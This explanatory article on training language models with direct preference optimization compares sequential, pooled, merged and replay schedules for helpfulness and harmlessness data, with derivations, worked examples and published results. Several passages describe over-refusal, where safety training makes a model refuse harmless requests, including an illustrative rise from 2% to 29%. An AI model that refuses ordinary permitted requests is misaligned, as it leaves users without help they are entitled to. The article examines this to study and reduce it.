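# Sequential versus mixed training on several preference datasets with direct preference optimization

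## Direct preference optimization and the ways to train it on several datasets

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons that mark one answer to a prompt as better than another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer first trains a separate reward model on the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score highly. DPO instead trains the language model directly on the comparisons with a single classification loss.

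Developers usually want a model to have more than one quality, such as helpfulness and safety, and the comparisons used to train each quality often come from different datasets. A developer can train on the datasets one after another, pool them in one run, or train a separate model on each and combine the weights. How much the choice matters depends partly on how the loss works and partly on what is in the data.

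### From preference pairs to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). To connect such pairs with probabilities, RLHF and DPO both commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater choosing $y_w$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

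$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

RLHF looks for the model with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen starting model. The size of the penalty is beta ($\beta$) times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so estimating it is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the score:

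$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both answers in a pair share a prompt and therefore share $Z(x)$, which cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

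Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from the frozen reference model. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward, a score for an answer that comes from the model's own probabilities rather than a separate reward model. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one.

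### One pair in numbers

Suppose a pair has the following log-probabilities and beta is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. Each log-probability is the sum over all the tokens of the answer, so values around −40 are ordinary for a short one.

| | Reference model | Trained model | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected answer | −40 | −43 | −3 | −0.3 |

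The reward margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. The logistic function maps this margin to 0.622, so the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. Before training, when the two models were identical, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.693.

With beta at 0.3, the same change in probabilities would give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.201. A higher beta keeps the model closer to the reference because the model can reach a low loss with a smaller change in probabilities.

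The gradient of the loss weights each pair by $\sigma$ of minus the margin. This weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.378 in the example and below 0.01 at a margin of 5, so pairs that the model already separates widely have almost no further influence. Rafailov and colleagues also tested a baseline that raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without this weighting, and it produced summaries made up mostly of one repeated word.

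### Four schedules for the same two datasets

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, in two stages, using up to 9,000 preference pairs for helpfulness and up to 9,000 for harmlessness.

**Sequential DPO** trains on the helpfulness pairs first, then continues from the resulting model on the harmlessness pairs. Bhandari and colleagues also change the reference model, using the finished first-stage model as the frozen reference for the second stage. Suppose the worked pair above is a helpfulness pair. When the second stage begins, its margin is still 0.5 against the original model but 0 against the new reference. If harmlessness training then shifts its log-probabilities to −41 and −42, the margin against the original model drops to 0.3. This drop is forgetting, which the second-stage loss does not reflect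 because the helpfulness pairs are no longer in the data. Bhandari and colleagues therefore score every stage against the original model, whichever reference they used in training.

**Mixed DPO** pools all 18,000 pairs and trains once, with one reference model throughout. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, write the pooled loss for $k$ datasets as

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \sum_{z \in \mathcal{D}_i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta; z)$$

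where $\mathcal{D}_i$ is dataset $i$, $z$ is one pair from it and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that dataset. Setting every $\alpha_i$ to 1 gives each pair the same weight, so a dataset three times as large has three times the pull. Setting $\alpha_i$ to $1/|\mathcal{D}_i|$ gives each dataset the same weight regardless of size. Corrado and colleagues object to both. The first makes the result an accident of how much data somebody collected, and the second can spend effort on an easy objective at the expense of a hard one. The mixing ratio is the share that each dataset ends up with, through weights or through the number of examples.

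In **model merging**, the developer independently trains two specialist models from the same starting model, one on each dataset, then combines their weights without further training. The simplest way to combine them is to average each parameter.

**Replay** follows the sequential schedule but mixes some examples from earlier datasets into later stages. The second stage might contain the 9,000 harmlessness pairs and 900 of the helpfulness pairs, so that the loss again reflects some of the decline in helpfulness.

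| | Training runs | Data needed | Adding a third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential DPO | One per dataset, in order | Only the current dataset | One more run |
| Mixed DPO | One | All datasets at once | A new run on everything |
| Model merging | One per dataset, in any order or in parallel | One dataset per run | One more specialist model and a new merge |
| Replay | One per dataset, in order | The current dataset and a sample of the old ones | One more run that includes old samples |

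In a single pass over the data, sequential DPO, mixed DPO and merging all process the same 18,000 pairs, so the practical differences are in access to the data and repetition of it. Sequential DPO is the only one of the four methods that works when the developer still has the old model but not the old data, and it suits a developer who gets new preference data after the first training has finished.

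Many of the experiments train LoRA adapters instead of the full model. A LoRA adapter leaves each original weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and training changes only those two. Bhandari and colleagues trained about 84 million adapter parameters, roughly 1% of the model. Adapters are small enough to save after every stage, which makes it easy to compare checkpoints. Whether the results carry over to training all the weights is an open question, which Bhandari and colleagues list among their limitations.

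### What the datasets contain

Four public datasets recur in this research. The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF come from separate conversations with different prompts. In PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, each answer has ratings on several dimensions.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two answers at each turn. To collect helpfulness data, they asked for assistance and chose the better answer. To collect harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, so safety training has to treat the other answer as the preferred one. Bai and colleagues later advised against this design because it steers conversations towards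 harm and yields few examples of good behaviour. The base collection has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 on helpfulness and only 2,000 on harmlessness, so pooling the whole collection with equal weight per pair gives a ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness data of about 73 to 27. The labels are also noisy, as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

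The annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF judged each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes 44,600 prompts and 166,800 preference labels, some of which record a single overall choice instead of two separate ones. The answers come from Llama-family models, and the safety labels cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. In the paper's harmlessness data, $y_w$ marks the more harmful answer, so copying this notation directly into the DPO loss would train a model to prefer more harmful answers.

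Releases of PKU-SafeRLHF also differ in size. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) reports 83,400 entries, while *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses a version with 10,000 entries alongside HH-RLHF. Results on PKU-SafeRLHF may therefore come from rather different data.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains 63,967 instructions. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each one, and GPT-4 rather than human raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is smaller, with 10,681 prompts and two answers to each. At least three human annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

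Bhandari and colleagues turned ratings like these into preference pairs. They made a verbosity dataset from HelpSteer2 by keeping the prompts whose two answers differed by at least one point on verbosity, which left 2,229 training pairs, and made a coherence dataset of 1,878 pairs in the same way. How much the two objectives have in common depends on the attributes chosen. Across HelpSteer2, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness but only 0.06 with verbosity, so training on correctness and then on helpfulness would hardly test competing objectives.

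When two labels compare the same pair of answers, they can directly contradict each other. If a prompt asks how to pick a lock, one answer may give instructions and the other may refuse. A helpfulness label can favour the first and a harmlessness label the second, so training on the two labels pushes the pair's margin in opposite directions. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* restricts its training to benign PKU-SafeRLHF entries on which the two labels agree, which shows that they disagree on others. Shared answers do not always lead to contradictions, however, and Bhandari and colleagues found no exactly reversed pairs in the subsets they drew from PKU-SafeRLHF.

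When the datasets have separate prompts, no pair of responses carries two opposed labels. In the HH-RLHF subsets that Bhandari and colleagues used, only 0.86% of prompts overlapped. Any interference must therefore come from how the model generalises from one kind of prompt to the other. Bai and colleagues observed this in reward models. Those trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, while those trained on both datasets together learned both.

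One familiar form of this interference is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Bai and colleagues warned that putting too much weight on avoiding harm produces "safe" answers that don't meet the user's need.

### Three ways to measure success

The test that needs the least compute uses log-probabilities on held-out pairs, which the developer kept out of training. Bhandari and colleagues report the mean reward margin and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin, where 50% means no change from the original model. The test is deterministic and tracks individual pairs, but it doesn't have the model generate any text. A positive margin also doesn't show that the model now gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. In the worked pair, log-probabilities of −41.5 for the preferred answer and −40.5 for the rejected answer would give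 a margin of +0.1, although the rejected answer is still likelier. Values of −45 and −50 would give +0.7, although the preferred answer has become less likely than it was before training. The mean can also rise because a few pairs gain a lot while many others decline, and Bhandari and colleagues saw margin and accuracy move in opposite directions in one of their runs.

Evaluation comes closer to actual use when the model answers new prompts and a person, another language model or a trained reward model compares or scores the answers. The wording of the judge's instructions can change which method wins. In a summarisation test by Rafailov and colleagues, people preferred DPO's summaries to those of a reinforcement-learning method 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt asked for concision and 47% when it did not, because GPT-4 chose longer and more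 repetitive summaries more often than people did. On individual comparisons, GPT-4 with the better prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (67% against 65%), so it is a usable judge, but its win rates are not reliable to within a few points.

Judges also mix objectives. In one example from Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 was asked only which reply was more helpful, and it chose a refusal to look up a named person's home address. Human raters can mix objectives too, depending on their instructions. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful harmless answers to evasive ones. They suspect this instruction lowered the scores of the earlier model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

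Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring procedure, which makes results easier to compare between papers. Corrado and colleagues use AlpacaEval 2.0 and IFEval for helpfulness, Toxigen for harmlessness, and MBPP and HumanEval for coding. Scoring methods differ between benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model as judge and has the weaknesses of that method, whereas the coding benchmarks run the program and check its output. Benchmarks also measure only what their tasks cover. A safety benchmark that counts harmful outputs gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything, so developers can detect over-refusal only if they also test the model on harmless requests.

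## What the theory predicts for staged and pooled training

The derivation of DPO predicts what sequential and mixed training would produce if every dataset had unlimited comparisons covering all possible answers, the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, the language model could represent any set of probabilities, and training continued until the loss reached its minimum. No real run meets these conditions. The ideal case is still useful because any forgetting it does not predict must come from a condition that real training does not meet.

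### Two stages under ideal conditions

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $r_1$ the hidden score behind the helpfulness labels and $r_2$ the hidden score behind the safety labels. DPO on the helpfulness data, with $\pi_0$ as the reference model, gives

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r_1(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where the sign $\propto$ leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The second stage repeats the step on the safety data, with $\pi_1$ as the reference:

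$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r_2(x,y)/\beta\big) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big((r_1(x,y)+r_2(x,y))/\beta\big)$$

After the second stage, the helpfulness score $r_1$ has the same weight in $\pi_2$ as it had in $\pi_1$. The order of the stages also makes no difference, because the two scores add together. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which applies staged DPO to models that take images as input, extends the result to any number of stages.

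Scores also add when both stages train the same objective. Two stages on identical helpfulness labels would give a factor of $\exp(2r_1/\beta)$, producing the same model as one stage at half the $\beta$. Two stages on closely related objectives, such as helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, would likewise mostly push the model further in a single direction.

Combining specialist models can produce the same target without a second stage of training. *PoEM* (2026) shows that if each specialist is the exact optimum for its own reward, multiplying their probabilities and dividing by those of the reference model gives $\pi_0 \exp((r_1+r_2)/\beta)$. This guarantee does not extend to model merging, which averages weights instead of multiplying probabilities.

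### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. Answer A gives full instructions for something risky, B gives general information with a warning, and C refuses. The starting model assigns each a probability of one third, and beta is 1. The helpfulness scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and their safety scores are 0, 1.5 and 2.

Helpfulness training multiplies the three probabilities by $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^0$, or 7.39, 2.72 and 1. After rescaling, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Safety training then multiplies these by 1, 4.48 and 7.39, which gives 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27 after rescaling. With safety first, the probabilities are 0.08, 0.35 and 0.57 after one stage and again 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27 after two, so the compromise answer B is the most likely after both stages in either order.

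Although the formula keeps $r_1$ intact, a test of helpfulness would show a decline. The average helpfulness score of the model's answers rises from 1.00 to 1.58 in the first stage and drops back to 1.00 in the second. The margin between A and C on helpfulness falls from 2 to 0. The two scores rank the answers in opposite orders, so no model can do well on both. A drop in the first objective after a second stage is thus weak evidence against the sequential schedule, unless a model trained on both objectives together avoids the drop.

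### The reference model in the second stage

The prediction changes if the second stage uses $\pi_0$ as its reference again. The ideal end point is then proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(r_2/\beta)$, which does not include $r_1$. This holds even when training continues from the weights of $\pi_1$, because the ideal end point depends only on the reference model and the labels. In the example, the probabilities end at 0.08, 0.35 and 0.57, the same as if the model had never been trained for helpfulness. Average helpfulness ends at 0.50, half its value before any training.

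The gradient weights show how stage 2 reverses the first stage. At the start of stage 2, the model prefers A to C by a margin of 2 relative to $\pi_0$, while the safety label prefers C. The margin on this label is therefore −2, which gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.88. With $\pi_1$ as the reference, the margin would be 0 and the weight 0.5. Resetting the reference to $\pi_0$ thus gives the largest weights to the pairs where the earlier objective disagrees with the new one. A real run stops before the minimum and would probably keep some of what the model learned in the first stage.

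Bhandari and colleagues update the reference in their experiments, so their results correspond to the case in which $r_1$ persists. *Sequential Preference Optimization* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) goes further and adds $r_1$ to the second-stage objective a second time.

Moving the reference may also help optimisation. If the preferred answers in a late stage are almost impossible under $\pi_0$, a model that learns to give them has a very large margin against $\pi_0$, and the gradient shrinks towards zero. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* makes this argument and adds that a new reference resets the KL divergence to zero at each stage. That divergence is measured only from the new reference, so the model can move further from $\pi_0$ with every stage, and no later loss limits the total distance.

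### SACPO: safety as a constraint

The examples so far give helpfulness and safety equal weight. A developer may instead want the most helpful model that meets a minimum standard of safety. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, prove that two stages can solve this problem too. Their method is called SACPO. With $r$ for helpfulness, $g$ for safety and $b$ for the minimum average safety score, the problem is

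$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[g(x,y)] \ge b$$

Their theorem states that the best model is

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Y(x)}\, \pi_r(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda^\star}{\beta}\, g(x,y)\Big)$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the ideal model for helpfulness alone, and $Y(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^\star$ is the weight on safety that is just large enough to meet the minimum. The second stage is then ordinary DPO on the safety data, with $\pi_r$ as the reference model and $\beta/\lambda^\star$ in place of $\beta$.

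In the three-answer example, the model trained only on helpfulness has an average safety score of 0.55, and equal weights raise it to 1.23. Raising the average to a required minimum of 1.4 takes a $\lambda^\star$ of about 1.3, so the second stage uses a beta of about 0.76. The resulting probabilities are 0.18, 0.48 and 0.34. The order of the stages still does not matter, as long as each dataset keeps its own beta. Swapping the betas, with safety first at 1 and helpfulness second at 0.76, would give a different model.

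The proof requires at least one model that strictly exceeds the safety minimum, which is known as the Slater condition. The condition is easy to satisfy in practice, since a model that ignores helpfulness and refuses any doubtful request will usually meet it. The proof also depends on the form of the KL penalty, which turns the sum of two scores into a product of two factors. Wachi and colleagues point out that the theorem fails for other measures of divergence. The theorem extends to several safety scores, with one further stage for each.

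The harder condition is that the first stage reaches $\pi_r$ exactly and the developer knows $\lambda^\star$. Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values for $\beta/\lambda$ instead of computing the right one. They also bound the damage from errors, assuming that both scores are linear functions of shared features. The bound grows exponentially with the estimation error divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the error is multiplied by 20 inside the exponential, so the guarantee is weak unless the estimates are very accurate.

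### Pooling the labels

Mixed DPO sees both labels for a pair in the same run. For unlimited data, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) writes the DPO loss in terms of the average probability $\bar p$ that a label prefers the first answer. With $m$ for the reward margin, the loss for a pair is

$$-\bar p \log \sigma(m) - (1-\bar p)\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)$ equals $\bar p$, so mixed DPO averages the preference probabilities of the two datasets, whereas sequential DPO adds their scores.

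In the example, A beats B in 73% of the helpfulness labels and 18% of the safety labels. When both datasets have equal shares, the average is 46% for A over B, 50% for A over C and 55% for B over C. No single set of scores matches all three averages exactly, and the closest fit gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31.

| Training | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
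| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Safety only, or sequential with the reference reset to $\pi_0$ | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| Sequential, either order, beta 1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Sequential, either order, beta 2 in both stages | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Mixed, beta 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
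| Mixed, beta 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 1.01 | 1.20 |

At the same beta, mixed DPO moves the model less than sequential DPO. Doubling beta in both sequential stages closes most of the gap because it halves the sum of the scores, making it an average. Part of an observed difference between the two schedules can therefore come from the amount of optimisation, which a developer could change while keeping the same schedule. Comparing the schedules fairly means trying several values of beta for each and looking at the best trade-offs each can reach.

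Beta explains only part of the difference. Mixed DPO also averages probabilities, which discards most of the information about how far apart two answers score on each objective. If two answers to a prompt are equally likely at first, and the first scores 2 higher on helpfulness but 5 lower on safety, sequential DPO at a beta of 1 gives the first answer a probability of 5%. Mixed DPO with equal shares of data gives it 44%, the average of 88% and 1%. Making the answer even more dangerous would barely change the mixed result, because half of the data would still be helpfulness labels, and most of those would still be in its favor. Raising the share of safety data to 90% would lower the probability to 9%.

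Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when labels depend on something the model cannot observe, such as which objective a rater had in mind, a single Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and no restriction on the scores. It concerns reward models, but DPO minimises the same loss with the implicit reward as the score.

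A ranking by Borda count can differ sharply from a ranking by average reward. In a synthetic test, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) applied DPO to pooled labels from simulated raters with different tastes, over options on a numerical scale. DPO favoured options near 0, largely in line with the Borda count, whereas the model with the best average reward favours options near −10 and 10.

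A developer can also settle conflicts before pooling, so that the loss doesn't average them. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for a strict rule under which unsafe answers should have zero probability. It swaps the labels if the more helpful answer in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. The ideal solution of one DPO run on the edited data is then the optimum under the strict rule, as long as the reference model gives safe answers some minimum probability on every prompt. If A were unsafe in the three-answer example, the probabilities would be 0, 0.73 and 0.27. By contrast, SACPO limits only the average level of harm, and a finite safety score never reduces an answer's probability to zero.

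### Datasets with different prompts

All of these conflicts arise when both datasets rank answers to the same prompt. A language model has a separate distribution over answers for each prompt, so the formulas apply to one prompt at a time. If a prompt occurs only in the helpfulness data, the safety loss contains no term for it, and training an ideal model on the safety data would not change its answers to that prompt. If the datasets share no prompts, sequential and mixed DPO would therefore produce the same model. The mixing ratio would have no effect, because the labels for each prompt would determine its optimum regardless of their share in the pool. The choice of reference would not matter either, because the first stage would not have changed the model's answers to the safety prompts.

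HH-RLHF is close to this case, since its two kinds of comparison share almost no prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite the combined HH-RLHF data as an example of labels that depend on a hidden objective. But an ideal model could largely infer the objective from the prompt, so their theorem applies to HH-RLHF mainly to the extent that a real model treats the two kinds of prompt alike.

Real models treat prompts alike to some degree, because the same weights produce every answer. Suppose a model has only one adjustable number, which is added to the log-odds of refusing on every prompt. If the model refuses 2% of harmless requests after helpfulness training, and safety training then raises the number by 3, the odds of refusing rise by a factor of about 20 and the model refuses 29% of harmless requests. A real model has billions of weights and can learn to tell harmful requests from harmless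 ones, but the safety loss does not directly penalize changes in its behaviour on harmless requests. When the datasets have no prompts in common, all forgetting happens through the shared weights.

DPO is derived from an objective that penalizes moving away from the reference model, but the DPO loss uses the reference only through its log-probabilities for the two answers in each training pair. If stage 2 contains only safety pairs, the model can change its answers to every helpfulness prompt without affecting the loss. Even on the safety prompts, the protection is incomplete. If the log-probabilities of both answers in a pair fall by 10, the margin and the loss stay the same, although other answers must have become more likely. Raising beta can help indirectly, because smaller changes on the safety pairs may disturb the rest of the model less. The loss would depend on the earlier behaviour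 only if stage 2 included old examples or a separate penalty on old prompts.

### Which assumptions fail in practice

Several of the ideal conditions fail in almost every experiment:

- The model cannot represent every policy. *PoEM* notes that a trained model may miss the optimum for its reward because of finite capacity and imperfect optimisation. A LoRA adapter narrows the range of possible changes further.
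- Many pairs carry a single label, not a measured probability. For such a pair considered alone, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. How far the model moves then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on beta. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores to their theory because the loss may otherwise have no minimum.
- A typical dataset compares two or a few answers per prompt, out of an astronomical number of possible ones. The worked example compares every answer with every other. With real data, the model has to generalise to all the answers that nobody labelled.
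- The second stage starts from the model that the first stage actually produced. Any mistake in it, such as a learned taste for length, becomes part of the new reference, and later stages inherit it.
- Raters are inconsistent, and one score per answer may not describe their choices. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the closest available fit, as in the pooled example.

When these conditions fail, order can matter. Wachi and colleagues found mostly similar results in both orders but a clear gap in some settings, which they suspect comes from limited capacity or optimisation error. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* reports a stronger effect when its three stages run from hard examples to easy ones. A measure of hallucinated objects worsened from 10.0 after the first stage to 11.3 after the second and 12.3 after the third, whereas hallucination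 generally declined in the easy-to-hard order. The stages differ in difficulty, not objective, and the loss has extra terms for images, so the experiment does not measure how order affects training for helpfulness and safety.

### sDPO: updating the reference on general preference data

In *sDPO*, a paper from the company Upstage AI, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether updating the reference model between steps helps. They started with SOLAR 10.7B after supervised fine-tuning and trained it on two general preference datasets, first about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca and then about 60,000 from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. The model from the first step served as both starting point and reference for the second. For comparison, they pooled the two datasets in one ordinary DPO run. They also tried sDPO on a random split of the pooled data.

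| | Average of four benchmarks | TruthfulQA | EQ-Bench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 69.51 | 58.80 | 60.48 | 7.14 |
| Mixed DPO | 72.67 | 67.90 | 61.02 | 7.35 |
| sDPO, OpenOrca then UltraFeedback | 74.31 | 72.45 | 68.83 | 7.43 |
| sDPO, random split | 72.56 | 67.81 | – | – |

The four benchmarks in the average are ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which score a model by the log-probabilities it assigns to fixed answers. The models write their own answers for EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, and for MT-Bench. The staged run beat the pooled run on most of these measures but scored slightly lower on MMLU, and about 70% of its lead in the four-benchmark average comes from TruthfulQA.

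The random split is the most informative comparison because it also updates the reference between steps, yet does no better than pooling. Updating the reference therefore cannot explain the gain by itself. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to training first on the dataset that the initial model already ranked more accurately. A run in the opposite order would test this explanation better, because a random split changes the composition of each step as well as the difficulty. The ideal theory also predicts a visible effect from the random split. Each part has the same mix of labels as the whole, so two steps should act like one step at half the beta. The near-identical scores suggest that the number of training steps outweighed this effect or that the benchmarks were not sensitive enough to show it.

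Kim and colleagues explain that a better reference model helps because it acts as a lower bound, since the loss pushes the trained model to separate preferred from rejected answers more widely than the reference does. This holds on average, but not necessarily for every pair. They found that training on OpenOrca alone improved the reference on the UltraFeedback pairs, raising the mean log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one from −38.60 to −25.10. The first dataset therefore helped with the second, unlike in the conflict between helpfulness and safety. The sDPO results support staged training on compatible data, but the benchmarks do not measure whether the model forgot the preferences from OpenOrca during the second step.

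Two further results fit the formula $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. When Kim and colleagues kept the new reference but restarted the second step from the original weights, the loss began much higher, as it should when the model and its reference differ. In separate runs on UltraFeedback, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model against three references. The benchmark average was 68.87 with the model's own starting point as the reference, 67.86 with a 70-billion-parameter model, and 70.13 with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through DPO. In the ideal case, the trained model keeps the effects of its reference's earlier training, so a reference with useful preference training can help even when it is no larger.

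## What a second training stage does to the first objective, and whether order matters

The ideal theory predicts that two DPO stages produce the same model in either order, and that training on new prompts leaves the answers to old ones unchanged. To test how far real training departs from these predictions, Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages on four pairs of objectives, in both orders, and measured both objectives after each stage.

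### Results on four pairs of objectives

The four pairs of objectives differ in how far they agree. HH-RLHF has helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons on separate prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two qualities, but many of its harmlessness comparisons are between a refusal and a clearly unsafe answer, which makes them easy to learn. The HelpSteer2 objectives, verbosity and coherence, can conflict because a longer answer leaves more opportunity for digression. In UltraFeedback, instruction-following and honesty both reward an accurate answer to the question.

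Each stage was one pass over its data with beta at 0.3. A pass took about 281 steps on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, 58 to 69 on HelpSteer2, and 875 on UltraFeedback, where the batches were smaller. Differences between datasets may therefore be partly due to the number of updates.

The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs in per cent, where 50 means no change from the original model.

| Dataset and order | First objective, after stage 1 | First objective, after stage 2 | Second objective, after stage 1 | Second objective, after stage 2 |
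|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness then helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 | 38.1 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness then harmlessness | 66.1 | 55.4 | 41.1 | 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity then coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 51.2 | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence then verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 45.3 | 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness then helpfulness | 95.6 | 95.9 | 51.4 | 58.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness then harmlessness | 67.3 | 57.4 | 73.5 | 95.4 |
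| UltraFeedback, instruction-following then honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty then instruction-following | 82.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 87.9 |

On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training removed about two thirds of the gain in helpfulness accuracy, while helpfulness training removed about a third of the gain in harmlessness accuracy. Based on the mean margins, helpfulness training typically raised the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one to 11 times their level in the original model. After harmlessness training, the odds were only about twice the original level. An ideal model would show neither loss, since the two datasets share almost no prompts.

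The second objective also scores lower. Helpfulness reaches 66.1% when it is trained first but only 57.8% when it is trained second, because harmlessness training had already lowered it to 38.1%.

Harmlessness accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF stays near 96% through later helpfulness training. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the safety signal, and a mean margin of 14 could indeed fall a long way before many pairs turned negative. But helpfulness training alone raised harmlessness accuracy from 50% to 73.5%, so the helpfulness data may not have opposed harmlessness, and this experiment can't show whether a strong safety signal would survive data that did. Helpfulness was less robust and lost 9.9 points when harmlessness training followed.

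On UltraFeedback, the second stage improves accuracy on both objectives in either order. The two datasets are nearly interchangeable. Training on instruction-following produced 84.3% accuracy on honesty, slightly more than the 82.4% from training on honesty itself. The second stage therefore acts largely as more training on the same objective, and the result is little evidence of how two different objectives interact.

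### Losses that do not depend on earlier training

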